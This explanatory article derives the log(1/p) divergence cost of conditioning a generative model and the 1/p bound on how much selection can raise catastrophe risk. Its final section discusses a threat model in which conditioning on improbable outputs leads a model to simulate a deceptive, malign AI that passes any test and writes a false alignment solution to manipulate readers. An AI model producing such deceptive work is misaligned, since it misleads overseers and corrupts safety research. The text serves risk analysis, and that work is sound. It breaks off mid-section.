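# Conditioning a generative model on an event of probability p: the log(1/p) divergence cost and the 1/p bound on catastrophe

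## What does it mean to condition a generative model on an event?

A generative model is a program that produces outputs at random, with probabilities learned from data. Language models produce text, and other generative models produce images, music or sequences of actions. Conditioning a model on an event means keeping only the outputs for which the event holds, without changing the relative odds among them. For example, someone can condition a language model on passing a test by asking it for a hundred plans and discarding those that fail. AI safety researchers study conditioning because it is a simple way to get better outputs than a model's average, and because it might also make rare, disastrous outputs more common.

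### Outputs, events and the conditioned distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) starts its analysis from this formula. A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, has probability 0.01. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete texts, called the base distribution and written P. If the user supplies a prompt, P is the distribution over what can follow it.

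An event is a set of complete outputs, such as "the text is a valid computer program" or "the line has exactly twelve syllables". The selected event A is the set of outputs that the selection keeps, and its probability under the base distribution is p = P(A). Whether an output belongs to A depends on the complete output, so the test comes after generation. For example, a line with eleven syllables fails the twelve-syllable test only once it has ended.

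Harm can also be treated as an event. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) models a safety check as a function that labels any token sequence harmless or harmful. In practice, a larger language model or human moderators do the labelling. The outputs that must not occur form the catastrophe event C, which has probability c = P(C) under the base distribution. Selecting on A requires somebody to be able to test for it, but C only has to be well defined, so a plan can belong to C without any reader noticing.

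The conditioned distribution, P_A, gives each output x in A the probability P(x)/p and every other output probability zero. Dividing by p makes the remaining probabilities sum to one, so p must be greater than zero. Take a model whose plans are poor with probability 0.70, sound with probability 0.25 and brilliant with probability 0.05. Conditioning on "not poor" means p = 0.30. Sound plans now have probability 0.25/0.30, about 0.83, and brilliant ones 0.05/0.30, about 0.17. Sound plans are still five times as common as brilliant ones. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) identify this preservation of relative probabilities as what distinguishes true conditioning from other ways of forcing a model to satisfy a constraint.

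### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from P_A is rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs from P until one belongs to A, then returns that output. The procedure reaches draw k + 1 with probability (1 − p)^k, and that draw produces a particular x in A with probability P(x). Summing P(x)(1 − p)^k over all k ≥ 0 gives P(x)/p, which is exactly the conditioned probability of x.

The expected number of draws, N, is 1/p. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the sampler where it started, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives 1/p. With p = 0.30 that is a little over three draws. Demanding tests can require far more. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains, such as generating valid test files for a database, which means more than 100 draws per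 accepted sample. The paper's algorithm records every opening it finds that cannot lead to a valid output and never tries it again, and its samples follow exactly the same distribution P_A. In the database experiments, its rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while an older adaptive method still rejected more than 99% after 1,000. The figure 1/p therefore applies to the naive procedure, and a better one can sometimes use fewer draws.

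At each step of generation, token masking removes every token that would break the constraint and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It is fast and its outputs satisfy the constraint, but they do not follow P_A. Suppose a model starts a text with "a" or "b" with equal probability, and the finished text is valid 1% of the time after "a" and 99% of the time after "b". Valid texts starting with "a" have a base probability of 0.5%. Since half of all texts are valid, exact conditioning doubles that to 1%. Masking allows both openings, because each has some valid ending, and then forces a valid ending, so half of its outputs start with "a". This makes valid texts starting with "a" a hundred times as common as in the base model, rather than twice as common, so results about conditioning do not automatically apply to masking.

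Prompting, by contrast, does condition the model, on the event that the text begins with certain tokens. Pachet and Roy point out that this needs no extra computation, since the model just continues from those tokens. But they prove that for events about the whole text, even computing p can be intractable, including for an event as simple as "the text ends after exactly L tokens". In their construction, a model writes random bits that encode a candidate solution to a logic puzzle, and stops immediately afterwards only if the solution is correct. The probability of stopping at that length is then the fraction of candidates that are correct, and counting correct solutions is a notoriously hard problem. Rejection sampling doesn't require knowing p, only checking whether each sample is in A, but it takes a very long time when p is tiny.

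### How far a distribution has moved

Selection and further training can both change a model's behaviour. In either case, Q denotes the resulting distribution, so P_A is one case of Q. The density ratio of an output x, Q(x)/P(x), is the factor by which the change multiplies the likelihood of x. Suppose training changes the planning model as follows.

| Plan | Base probability P | Altered probability Q | Density ratio | Natural log of ratio |
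|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| Sound | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| Brilliant | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.39 |

The ratios here are for whole outputs. Small per-token increases in probability compound, so if every token of a 1,000-token text becomes 1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses the table into one number by averaging the last column with the altered probabilities as weights:

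KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.40 × (−0.56) + 0.40 × 0.47 + 0.20 × 1.39, or about 0.24 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so this is about 0.35 bits. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an observer who sees the outputs and wonders whether P or Q produced them. If Q did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for Q that the observer should expect to collect. A brilliant plan favours Q by four to one and a poor plan favours P by seven to four, but on average the evidence for Q grows by 0.24 nats per plan. Because the evidence is measured in logarithms, it adds up across independent outputs, so the observer should expect 0.48 nats from two plans.

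Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. In the table the largest ratio is 4, so the max-divergence is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. The KL divergence and the max-divergence both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which have a parameter called the order. The KL divergence has order 1 and the max-divergence has order infinity (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, which swaps the letters P and Q). The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the max-divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. This also follows from the definitions, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. A KL divergence of 0.24 nats mainly reflects typical outputs of Q, because an output that Q rarely produces contributes little to it even if its density ratio is enormous.

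KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example, swapping the two distributions to weight by the base probabilities gives KL(P||Q) of about 0.20 instead of 0.24. In other cases the difference can be infinite. Suppose a human never presses a certain button and a model presses it 1% of the time. The divergence weighted by the human's probabilities is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, because the model gives 99% probability to what the human always does. It becomes infinite when weighted by the model's probabilities, because the model sometimes does something the human never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use a similar two-outcome case to show that a small divergence in one direction doesn't guarantee a small one in the other.

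For safety, the relevant direction is KL(Q||P), with the altered distribution first. It grows large when Q makes common what P made very rare, but it only mildly penalizes Q for dropping things that P used to do. Such losses, as when a model stops writing poor plans, are not a safety concern. From here on, "KL divergence" means KL(Q||P) unless stated otherwise.

### From a safe human to a safe imitator

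Let the demonstrator, H, be the distribution of a human's behaviour, and let the imitator, M, be a model trained to reproduce it. If M matches H exactly, every event has the same probability under both, so a terrible act that the human would commit only once in a billion attempts is equally rare for M. This is attractive because nobody has to list the terrible acts in advance or write a rule against each of them.

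Errors in real imitators weaken the inference, but a version of it can still be proved. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that starts with no knowledge and learns while acting. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the human assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose instead. If an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, they prove an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. They assume that the true human policy is among the hypotheses, which they concede is often unrealistic.

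A faithful imitator is also only as good as the human it imitates. Its typical plan is a typical human plan, and few people would build an advanced model to get one. People want the plan the human would have produced on an exceptional day, or one better than any human has written so far. The post *Conditioning Generative Models* collects proposals for getting such work from a model, to be used in research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. One prompt introduces a researcher, Alice, who has proved 132 theorems. Another asks for a textbook from the year 4000, written in a world that restricted computing hardware and spent two thousand years on the alignment problem.

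Both prompts describe something improbable, which raises doubts about them. A commenter on the post argued that when a model has to explain very unlikely observations, it may assign much of the probability to sinister explanations, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over and staging the scene. Another commenter replied by asking why that should be likelier than humans simply having done something odd, given how much the model has learned about the actual world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that asking for more from a predictive model means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk that its outputs are unsafe even though they are predictions of what humans would write.

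These arguments depend on what a model would infer about an imagined world, which is hard to determine. Selection on finished outputs is a cleaner case, because the base distribution stays the same and the only addition is a test with a known pass rate. Suppose a developer has a model that imitates human engineers writing plans, and keeps only plans that score very well on some test. One plan in 1,000 passes, so p = 1/1,000, and rejection sampling takes 1,000 drafts on average per accepted plan. Suppose also that one plan in a billion would lead to catastrophe if carried out, so c = 1/1,000,000,000. Without selection, a model producing one plan per second would produce a catastrophic one about every 32 years.

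Probabilities that small are hard to measure but still meaningful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats the chance of a harmful output as small but nonzero even for models that pass as safe, and estimates it by sampling from a second model that produces harm more often, then correcting for the difference. One-in-a-billion events deserve attention because, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda observe, people keep truly devastating events well below a 1% chance, but nothing similar limits how bad a one-in-a-billion event can be. They would worry far more about an event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% than about one whose probability rises from 1% to 2%.

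The developer now applies the test, which measures how good a plan looks and was not designed to detect catastrophes. Every catastrophic plan might fail it, in which case selection would remove the danger entirely. Or the qualities that earn a high score, such as ambition and disregard for the usual constraints, might also make a plan dangerous, so that catastrophic plans pass far more often than ordinary ones. The developer knows only that one plan in 1,000 passes (p) and that one in a billion was catastrophic before selection (c), which is not enough to determine which possibility is true. The developer needs to know how common catastrophic plans can be among those that pass.

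## Why does conditioning cost exactly log(1/p) nats?

The developer's test passes one plan in 1,000, so the KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base distribution, KL(P_A||P), is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. This value depends only on the pass rate, whatever the test looks for and whatever mix of plans the model writes. For any selected event of probability p, the divergence is log(1/p).

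### The proof

An output x in A has probability P(x) before selection and P(x)/p afterwards, so its density ratio P_A(x)/P(x) is 1/p. The factor P(x) cancels, which makes the ratio the same for common outputs as for rare ones. Outputs outside A have probability zero under P_A and add nothing to an average weighted by P_A. Summing over A therefore gives

KL(P_A||P) = Σ P_A(x) ln(P_A(x)/P(x)) = Σ P_A(x) ln(1/p) = ln(1/p).

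The last step holds because the probabilities P_A(x) sum to one. In the earlier example, "not poor" has probability p = 0.30, so conditioning on it makes sound and brilliant plans both 3.33 times as common, and the KL divergence is ln 3.33, or 1.20 nats.

In *Lower Tails via Relative Entropy*, Kozma and Samotij (2021) first treat the case where all outputs are equally likely, then prove the identity this way. In the equally likely case, the divergence can be found by counting. A card drawn from a shuffled deck has 52 possibilities, or 13 if it is known to be a heart. The divergence is ln 52 − ln 13 = ln 4, which equals ln(1/p) because a quarter of the deck is hearts.

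| Pass rate p | Cost in nats | Cost in bits | Expected draws per accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.91 | 9.97 | 1,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.82 | 19.93 | 1,000,000 |

Moving from a one-in-a-thousand test to a one-in-a-million test makes naive rejection sampling a thousand times slower, but it only doubles the divergence.

Information theorists call −ln p the surprisal of an event with probability p. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in estimating which of many uncertain options is best. When surprisal is measured in bits, each additional bit halves the share of outputs that survive selection. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1,024 and a surprisal of 10 bits, so the developer's test is about as selective as requiring that result.

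The identity also makes it simpler for an observer to judge whether outputs come from P or from the altered distribution. In the earlier example of a retrained model, the evidence varied from plan to plan. Under conditioning, every accepted plan is 1/p times as likely under P_A as under P, so with the developer's test, each accepted plan carries exactly 6.9 nats of evidence for P_A.

The divergence equals log(1/p) only when the output alone determines whether it passes. If human reviewers are inconsistent, log(1/p) is only an upper bound. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) states the result in this weaker form, for events that may depend on more than the output. A short proof in *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (Ko, 2026) shows why the bound holds. An output's density ratio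 is its own chance of passing divided by p, which is at most 1/p. Suppose a reviewer rejects every poor plan and tosses a coin to decide on each of the others. The coin halves the pass rate to 0.15, which doubles the number of drafts needed and raises ln(1/p) to 1.90 nats. The true divergence is still 1.20 nats, because the coin does not affect which kinds of plan pass.

### Other measures of distance

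The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. The Rényi divergence of order α, for any positive α other than 1, averages a power of the ratio and takes the logarithm afterwards:

D_α(Q||P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ Q(x) (Q(x)/P(x))^(α−1)

Rényi divergences of higher order give more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios, but for P_A every ratio is 1/p. The sum is therefore (1/p)^(α−1), its logarithm is (α − 1) ln(1/p), and dividing by α − 1 leaves ln(1/p). Van Erven and Harremoës give this as the first example in their survey and remark that the factor 1/(α − 1) makes the result independent of the order. The max-divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio, is also ln(1/p).

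The KL divergence and the max-divergence are equal only for conditioned distributions. If the average of the log ratio equals its maximum, every output that Q can produce must have the same ratio. Q is then P restricted to some set and rescaled, which is the definition of conditioning. For a model with an uneven ratio, such as the retrained planning model, the KL divergence alone does not determine the largest ratio.

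Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Ko writes it as one minus the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller probability is P(x) inside A and zero outside it, so the sum is p and the distance is 1 − p. This is the gap for A itself, whose probability rises from p to 1. Unlike the log(1/p) divergence, the distance approaches a maximum of 1 as tests get harder, so it barely distinguishes very different amounts of selection. It is 0.999 for a one-in-a-thousand test and 0.999999 for a one-in-a-million test.

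The reverse divergence KL(P||P_A) is infinite whenever p is below one, as in the earlier button example, even if the filter removes only one output in a billion. Berman and colleagues face this sensitivity in their proofs, where events too rare to affect the result can make a KL divergence infinite, so they define a smoothed version that ignores such events.

### The cheapest way to guarantee an event

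Conditioning is one way to make sure that A always happens. A developer could instead train the model until it never fails the test, or mask tokens during generation. Let Q be any distribution that produces only outputs in A. For each of those outputs,

Q(x)/P(x) = (Q(x)/P_A(x)) × (P_A(x)/P(x)),

and the second factor is always 1/p. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||P_A) + ln(1/p).

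A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Kozma and Samotij derive the non-negativity from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1. So every method that guarantees A produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is at least ln(1/p), and only conditioning attains this minimum.

A model that writes only brilliant plans also avoids poor ones. Its divergence from the base model is ln 20, about 3.00 nats. Avoiding poor plans requires 1.20 nats of that. The other 1.79 come from favoring brilliant plans over other acceptable ones, which the guarantee against poor plans does not require (the parts don't add up to 3.00 because of rounding).

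Masking in the earlier example, where half of all texts were valid, also diverges from the original model more than necessary, though unintentionally. Exact conditioning on validity has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a single token follows the opening, masking produces valid texts with each opening half the time, and its divergence is 2.31 nats. Both procedures always produce valid text, but masking's divergence is more than three times as large.

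Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, interprets this equation geometrically. He treats KL divergence as the counterpart of squared distance, which makes the equation an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with the right angle at P_A. He calls the member of a set of distributions closest to P the projection of P onto that set. For a general convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members), with the projection in place of P_A, he proves only that the left side is at least as large as the right. The distributions confined to A form a convex set, and for this set the two sides are equal because the density ratio of P_A to P is constant on A.

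Of all the distributions that guarantee the event, the conditioned one is closest to the base distribution. Masking usually takes less computing time, though, and being close to the base distribution doesn't make the outputs good. If half of the base model's valid programs contain a security flaw, half of the conditioned model's programs will too.

### Guaranteeing an event part of the time

Training rarely makes a model pass a test every time. Suppose the altered distribution produces A with probability q, which is greater than p and less than one. Let B be the set of outputs outside A. Inside A, the density ratio of x factors into q/p and the ratio between the two conditioned distributions, Q_A(x)/P_A(x). Inside B, it factors in the same way, with (1 − q)/(1 − p) in place of q/p. Averaging the logarithms gives

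KL(Q||P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q KL(Q_A||P_A) + (1 − q) KL(Q_B||P_B).

The last two terms measure how much Q changes the relative probabilities of outputs within A and within B. Both can be zero, so the smallest possible divergence for a given q is the sum of the first two terms. As q approaches one, that sum approaches ln(1/p).

The mixture qP_A + (1 − q)P_B attains the minimum. To sample from it, a developer would, with probability q, return a plan that passed the test, and otherwise return one that failed. Developers are unlikely to do this deliberately, but no other method can reach the same pass rate with less divergence. The same formula applies to events that nobody wants. If the base model passes a test once in 1,000 tries, any change that raises the pass rate to 10% requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats from the base model. A pass rate of 50% requires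 at least 2.76 nats, 99% at least 6.78, and 100% at least 6.91.

Philosophers call the mixture Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. *Updating Probabilities* identifies it as the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence among those that give the event the required probability. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves that the same update minimizes KL divergence for an agent who believes any proposition whose probability reaches a threshold. When this agent learns a proposition, it raises the proposition's probability only to the threshold. The paper also shows that this update changes the distribution less than ordinary conditioning does, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability.

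In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) study how to make a generative model produce some class of outputs at a chosen rate while staying as close as possible to a base model. They prove that, if the model can represent any distribution, the best solution multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential factor and rescales. For a single class A, the factor is a constant k inside A and 1 outside it, which again gives the mixture. Raising A's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/2 requires k = 999. No finite k makes A certain, because outputs outside A keep some weight, so full conditioning is the limit as k goes to infinity. The theorem's conditions exclude that case.

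A real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture, and computing the constraint exactly is usually intractable. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tune with approximate objectives, one of which adds a penalty for missing the target rate. Their methods substantially reduced the error in models of proteins, images and text with up to nine billion parameters. A model that reaches the target rate may still have changed the relative probabilities of outputs within the class. In that case the formula gives only a lower bound on the divergence, and the actual value has to be measured.

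### Where the cost falls in a text

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum under Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which Berman and colleagues list among its standard properties. Under this rule, the total divergence is the sum over all positions of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions given the text so far, averaged over texts sampled from Q.

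We can track the cost of conditioning token by token. Let s be the probability, under the base model, that the text so far will end up in A. Before the first token s equals p, and at the end of an accepted text it equals one. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the new value of s divided by the old one, so a token that doubles s becomes twice as likely. The logarithms of these factors add up to ln 1 − ln p = ln(1/p) for every accepted text, though the individual factors can differ between texts.

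In the example with the openings "a" and "b", s starts at 0.50. An opening "b" raises it to 0.99, and an opening "a" lowers it to 0.01. The conditioned model therefore starts with "b" 99% of the time, and the divergence on the first token is 0.64 nats. The remaining tokens add 0.06 nats on average, for a total of 0.69. The rare valid text that starts with "a" has a log ratio of −3.91 on its first token, because conditioning makes that opening much less common, and +4.61 on the rest, which also gives a total of 0.69.

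The divergence can therefore fall on very few tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token text must begin with a word that the base model would choose once in 1,000 times. The first token accounts for all 6.9 nats, and after it the conditioned and base models have identical next-token distributions. The average over the text is 0.007 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for a negligible change.

A condition can also spread the divergence evenly across tokens. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of using a certain word at each step, whatever came before, and the condition is that the word never appears in 1,000 tokens. Each token then adds about 0.01 nats, close to the average in the previous case. The total is 10.05 nats, because the base model avoids the word in only about one text in 23,000.

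### Several conditions in a row

Developers often apply one filter after another. If B now stands for a second test, the probability of passing both is P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the pass rate of the second test among outputs that passed the first. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(1/P(A and B)) = ln(1/P(A)) + ln(1/P(B|A)).

The divergences from successive tests add, and the total does not depend on the order of the tests. If each of twenty tests passes half of the remaining outputs, the total is 20 bits, or 13.86 nats. Each test seems undemanding by itself, but a developer who applies all twenty keeps only one output in 1,048,576.

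The divergence added by a second test depends on its pass rate among outputs that passed the first. Suppose two tests each pass one plan in 1,000 from the base model. If they are independent, applying both gives a total divergence of 13.8 nats. If exactly the same plans pass both, the total stays at 6.9 nats. If the tests select for conflicting qualities, so that only one in 100,000 of the plans that passed the first also passes the second, the total is 18.4 nats. A developer can't tell which case applies from the two separate pass rates alone, and has to count how many outputs the second test removes after the first.

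This agreement between updating in stages and updating all at once is a reason to measure the change with KL divergence. Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non–stochastic information*, define an update as the distribution that minimizes an expected loss plus a divergence from the original distribution. The loss expresses the new information, which can be a yes-or-no event or something less definite, such as that a quantity is probably close to zero. They prove that, among divergences that average a convex function of the density ratio, only KL divergence (up to a constant factor) always gives the same result whether one applies two separate pieces of information in turn or together.

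The theorem matters most for graded information of this kind. For pass-or-fail tests, ordinary conditioning is also the closest distribution that guarantees the event under any strictly convex member of the family, because a constant ratio minimizes any such average. But the size of the move would depend on which member is used, and these sizes generally wouldn't add.

### Origins and later uses

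The identity is part of a theory of updating developed in statistics and physics. Smith and colleagues trace the minimization problem to Jaynes (1957), Kullback (1959) and Csiszar (1975). Csiszar credits Kullback with showing the problem's basic role in statistics, and notes that it also appears in Jaynes's work on maximizing entropy and in Sanov's on the probabilities of large deviations from an average. The resulting rule, minimum relative entropy updating, is to adopt the distribution closest to the old one among those that fit the new information. Ordinary conditioning is the case where the new information is that A has happened.

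*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) calls the link between the two classical and limits it to cases where conditioning is unambiguous. Ambiguity arises for events of probability zero, such as a random point on a sphere landing exactly on a given circle, because different ways of approaching the event give different conditioned distributions. The formula ln(1/p) also has no finite value at p = 0. This problem doesn't arise for a language model that writes finite texts, since any event it can produce has a positive probability.

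Mathematicians now use the identity mostly in the other direction, to bound an event's probability from the divergence that conditioning on it produces. Kozma and Samotij use it to estimate how often a random network contains unusually few triangles, and they give a short proof of a classic bound on coin tosses by the same method. For example, conditioning 100 fair tosses on at most 30 heads produces a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the unknown probability of that event. Because the original tosses are independent, this divergence is at least the sum of the divergences for the individual tosses. Under the condition, the average chance of heads per toss is at most 0.3, and the partial-guarantee formula gives 0.082 nats for a move from 0.5 to 0.3. The total is therefore at least 8.2 nats, so p is at most e^(−8.2), or about 1 in 3,700.

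Berman and colleagues use the result in cryptography. They study a dishonest prover who has to convince many verifiers at once, and they condition on the event that all of them accept. Ko uses it in work on data structures, to show that conditioning a uniformly random input on an event of probability p lowers its entropy by at most log(1/p). For example, a uniformly random string of 100 bits keeps at least 90 bits of entropy after conditioning on any event of probability 1/1,000.

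## How much more likely can conditioning make a catastrophe?

Conditioning on an event of probability p multiplies the probability of any other event by at most 1/p. In the running example, one plan in 1,000 passes the developer's test, and one in a billion is catastrophic before selection. By the 1/p bound, at most one plan in a million is catastrophic after selection.

### The proof

The probability of a catastrophe among outputs that pass is

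P(C|A) = P(C and A)/p ≤ P(C)/p = c/p.

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The inequality holds because the catastrophic plans that pass are a subset of all catastrophic plans. If a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being catastrophic and a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, then a plan that passes has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. For someone carrying out one plan per second, selection could cut the average wait for a catastrophic plan from 32 years to 11.6 days.

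Rejection sampling also shows where the factor of 1/p comes from. Each accepted plan takes 1/p drafts on average, and each draft is catastrophic with probability c, so the expected number of catastrophic drafts per accepted plan is c/p. The accepted plan is one of those drafts, so its probability of being catastrophic is at most c/p. Suppose p is 1/1000, c is one in a billion, and a developer writes one draft per second. A catastrophic draft then appears once every 32 years on average. Using only the drafts that pass can't make catastrophic plans more frequent than that, but it leaves the developer with a thousandth as many plans to use.

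Nobody can prove a tighter bound from p and c alone, because the test might pass every catastrophic plan. Once c is as large as p, the bound is useless. If one plan in a billion is catastrophic and the test passes only one in a billion, the accepted plans and the catastrophic ones could be exactly the same. With the same c, a developer who tolerates a one-in-a-million risk per plan can use the bound to justify a test that passes one plan in 1,000, but not a stricter one. Twenty successive tests that each pass half of the remaining plans would raise the bound to about one in 950.

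### The exact factor

Bayes' rule gives the exact probability:

P(C|A) = c × P(A|C)/p.

Here P(A|C) is the pass rate among catastrophic plans, and selection multiplies the probability of such plans by P(A|C)/p. Some possibilities for the developer's test follow.

| Catastrophic plans that pass | Factor | Probability of catastrophe after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
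| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| All | 1,000 | 1 in a million |

Conditioning on passing the test leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged when passing is independent of being catastrophic, and multiplies it by 1/p only when every catastrophic plan passes. A test can reject most catastrophic plans and still make them more common among the plans that remain. For example, if a test accepts 1 in 10 catastrophic plans but only 1 in 1,000 plans overall, an accepted plan is 100 times as likely to be catastrophic as a plan drawn without the test.

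Catastrophic plans can meet the condition unusually often even if nobody intends harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), which is about sampling from the best-scoring fraction of a model's outputs, gives the example of asking for the work of an extremely capable person. The model might simulate a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Errors in the score can have a similar effect if the largest errors raise the scores of dangerous plans.

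Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives distribution shift as the main reason to study tiny probabilities, because a shift can raise them a lot. Conditioning on an event of probability p is a shift that can multiply them by at most 1/p. Other kinds of retraining can make a one-in-a-billion output common.

### Expected harm

Catastrophes differ in size, and some plans do harm only if the people carrying them out are unlucky. The bound extends to these cases. Let cost(x) be the expected harm from output x, which can be zero but not negative. Then

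E[cost|A] = Σ P(x) cost(x)/p, summed over x in A, ≤ E[cost]/p.

The inequality holds because extending the sum to outputs outside A can only add to it. If we set the cost to 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others, we recover the bound on probability.

Suppose that one plan in 100 causes $1,000 of damage and one in a billion causes $10 billion. Each kind contributes $10 to the expected damage, which is $20 per plan. The one-in-1,000 test can multiply this by at most 1,000, to $20,000. The actual maximum is lower here because the $1,000 plans make up 1% of drafts and only 0.1% of drafts pass, so at most a tenth of those plans can pass. The worst test would accept every $10 billion plan and otherwise only $1,000 plans, for an expected damage of about $11,000 per accepted plan.

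For the 1/p bound to hold, the developer has to count harms without subtracting benefits. If half of all plans lose $10 and the other half gain $10, the average loss is zero, so dividing it by p gives a bound of zero. But a test that kept only the losing plans would raise the average loss to $10. The safety guarantee for quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a base distribution, uses the bound that counts only harms.

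### Repeated use

A one-in-a-million risk is small for a single plan, but developers may use a model many times. If each of n independent draws is catastrophic with probability r, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For a million draws with r at one in a million, this chance is about 63%. For a million unselected plans, with r at one in a billion, it would be 0.1%.

To keep the total risk below 1%, the developer could use about 10,000 selected plans, compared with about 10 million unselected ones. When the total risk is small, it is close to n × r. It can't exceed n × r, even if the draws are not independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the expected number of catastrophes.

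In a real deployment, the risk varies from one prompt to another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. If prompt i has elicitation probability r_i and the model answers each prompt once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − ∏(1 − r_i). Many small probabilities can therefore add up to a large risk. If the developer resamples answers until one passes a test, the 1/p bound applies to each prompt with that prompt's own pass rate. Even if one answer in 1,000 passes overall, only one in a million may pass for some prompts, and for those prompts the bound allows a millionfold increase in risk.

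Testing before release is unlikely to reveal a risk this small. If one in a million selected plans is catastrophic, a developer who checks 1,000 of them has about a 0.1% chance of finding a catastrophic one. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, observe that a harmful behaviour with this frequency will rarely appear in testing but almost inevitably will after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* considers models that answer billions of queries a day. At a rate of one in a million, a billion answers would contain about 1,000 harmful ones.

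Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from small tests. They measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of prompts, fit a trend to the ten highest, and extrapolate it to the much larger number of prompts expected in deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and a small sample can miss the most extreme prompts.

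### When a malign AI might be the author

Conditioning reaches the 1/p limit if every catastrophic output passes the test. Researchers have worried about one such case, in which a model predicts the writing of a malign AI that can pass any test. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of what text the world would contain. Such a model has to infer who could have written a text, and the answer depends on how good the text is. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from top human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

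The paper also gives an example from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model wrote a bland article on the future of AI, then added that an AI had written it. When asked to name the author before writing the article, it answered "Sophia". This is weak evidence for the general claim because, as the paper acknowledges, fine-tuning may have inclined the model to describe itself as an AI.

Conditioning becomes dangerous when a user asks for something that humans are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem within a year. A good predictor compares the possible explanations for such a text, including that humans made a sudden breakthrough and that a deceptive AI wrote a false solution to manipulate its readers. The training data need not contain any text by such an AI, as long as the model gives some probability to its existence. The model doesn't have to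 be superintelligent either, since even a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a dangerous source of advice.

The 1/p bound applies to any event to which the model assigns a probability, even one that readers can't observe, so C can be the event that a malign AI wrote the text. Suppose the model gives C a prior probability of one in a million, the AI always passes the test, and human authors pass one time in 100,000. The overall pass rate p is then about 0.000010 from humans plus 0.000001 from the AI, or 0.000011. The probability that the AI wrote an accepted text is 0.000001/0.000011, or about 9%. This equals c/p, the maximum the bound allows.

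james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, express the same calculation in odds. If a condition has probability x without a manipulative AI and probability 1 with one, observing it multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. With a prior of one in a million, the results are as follows.

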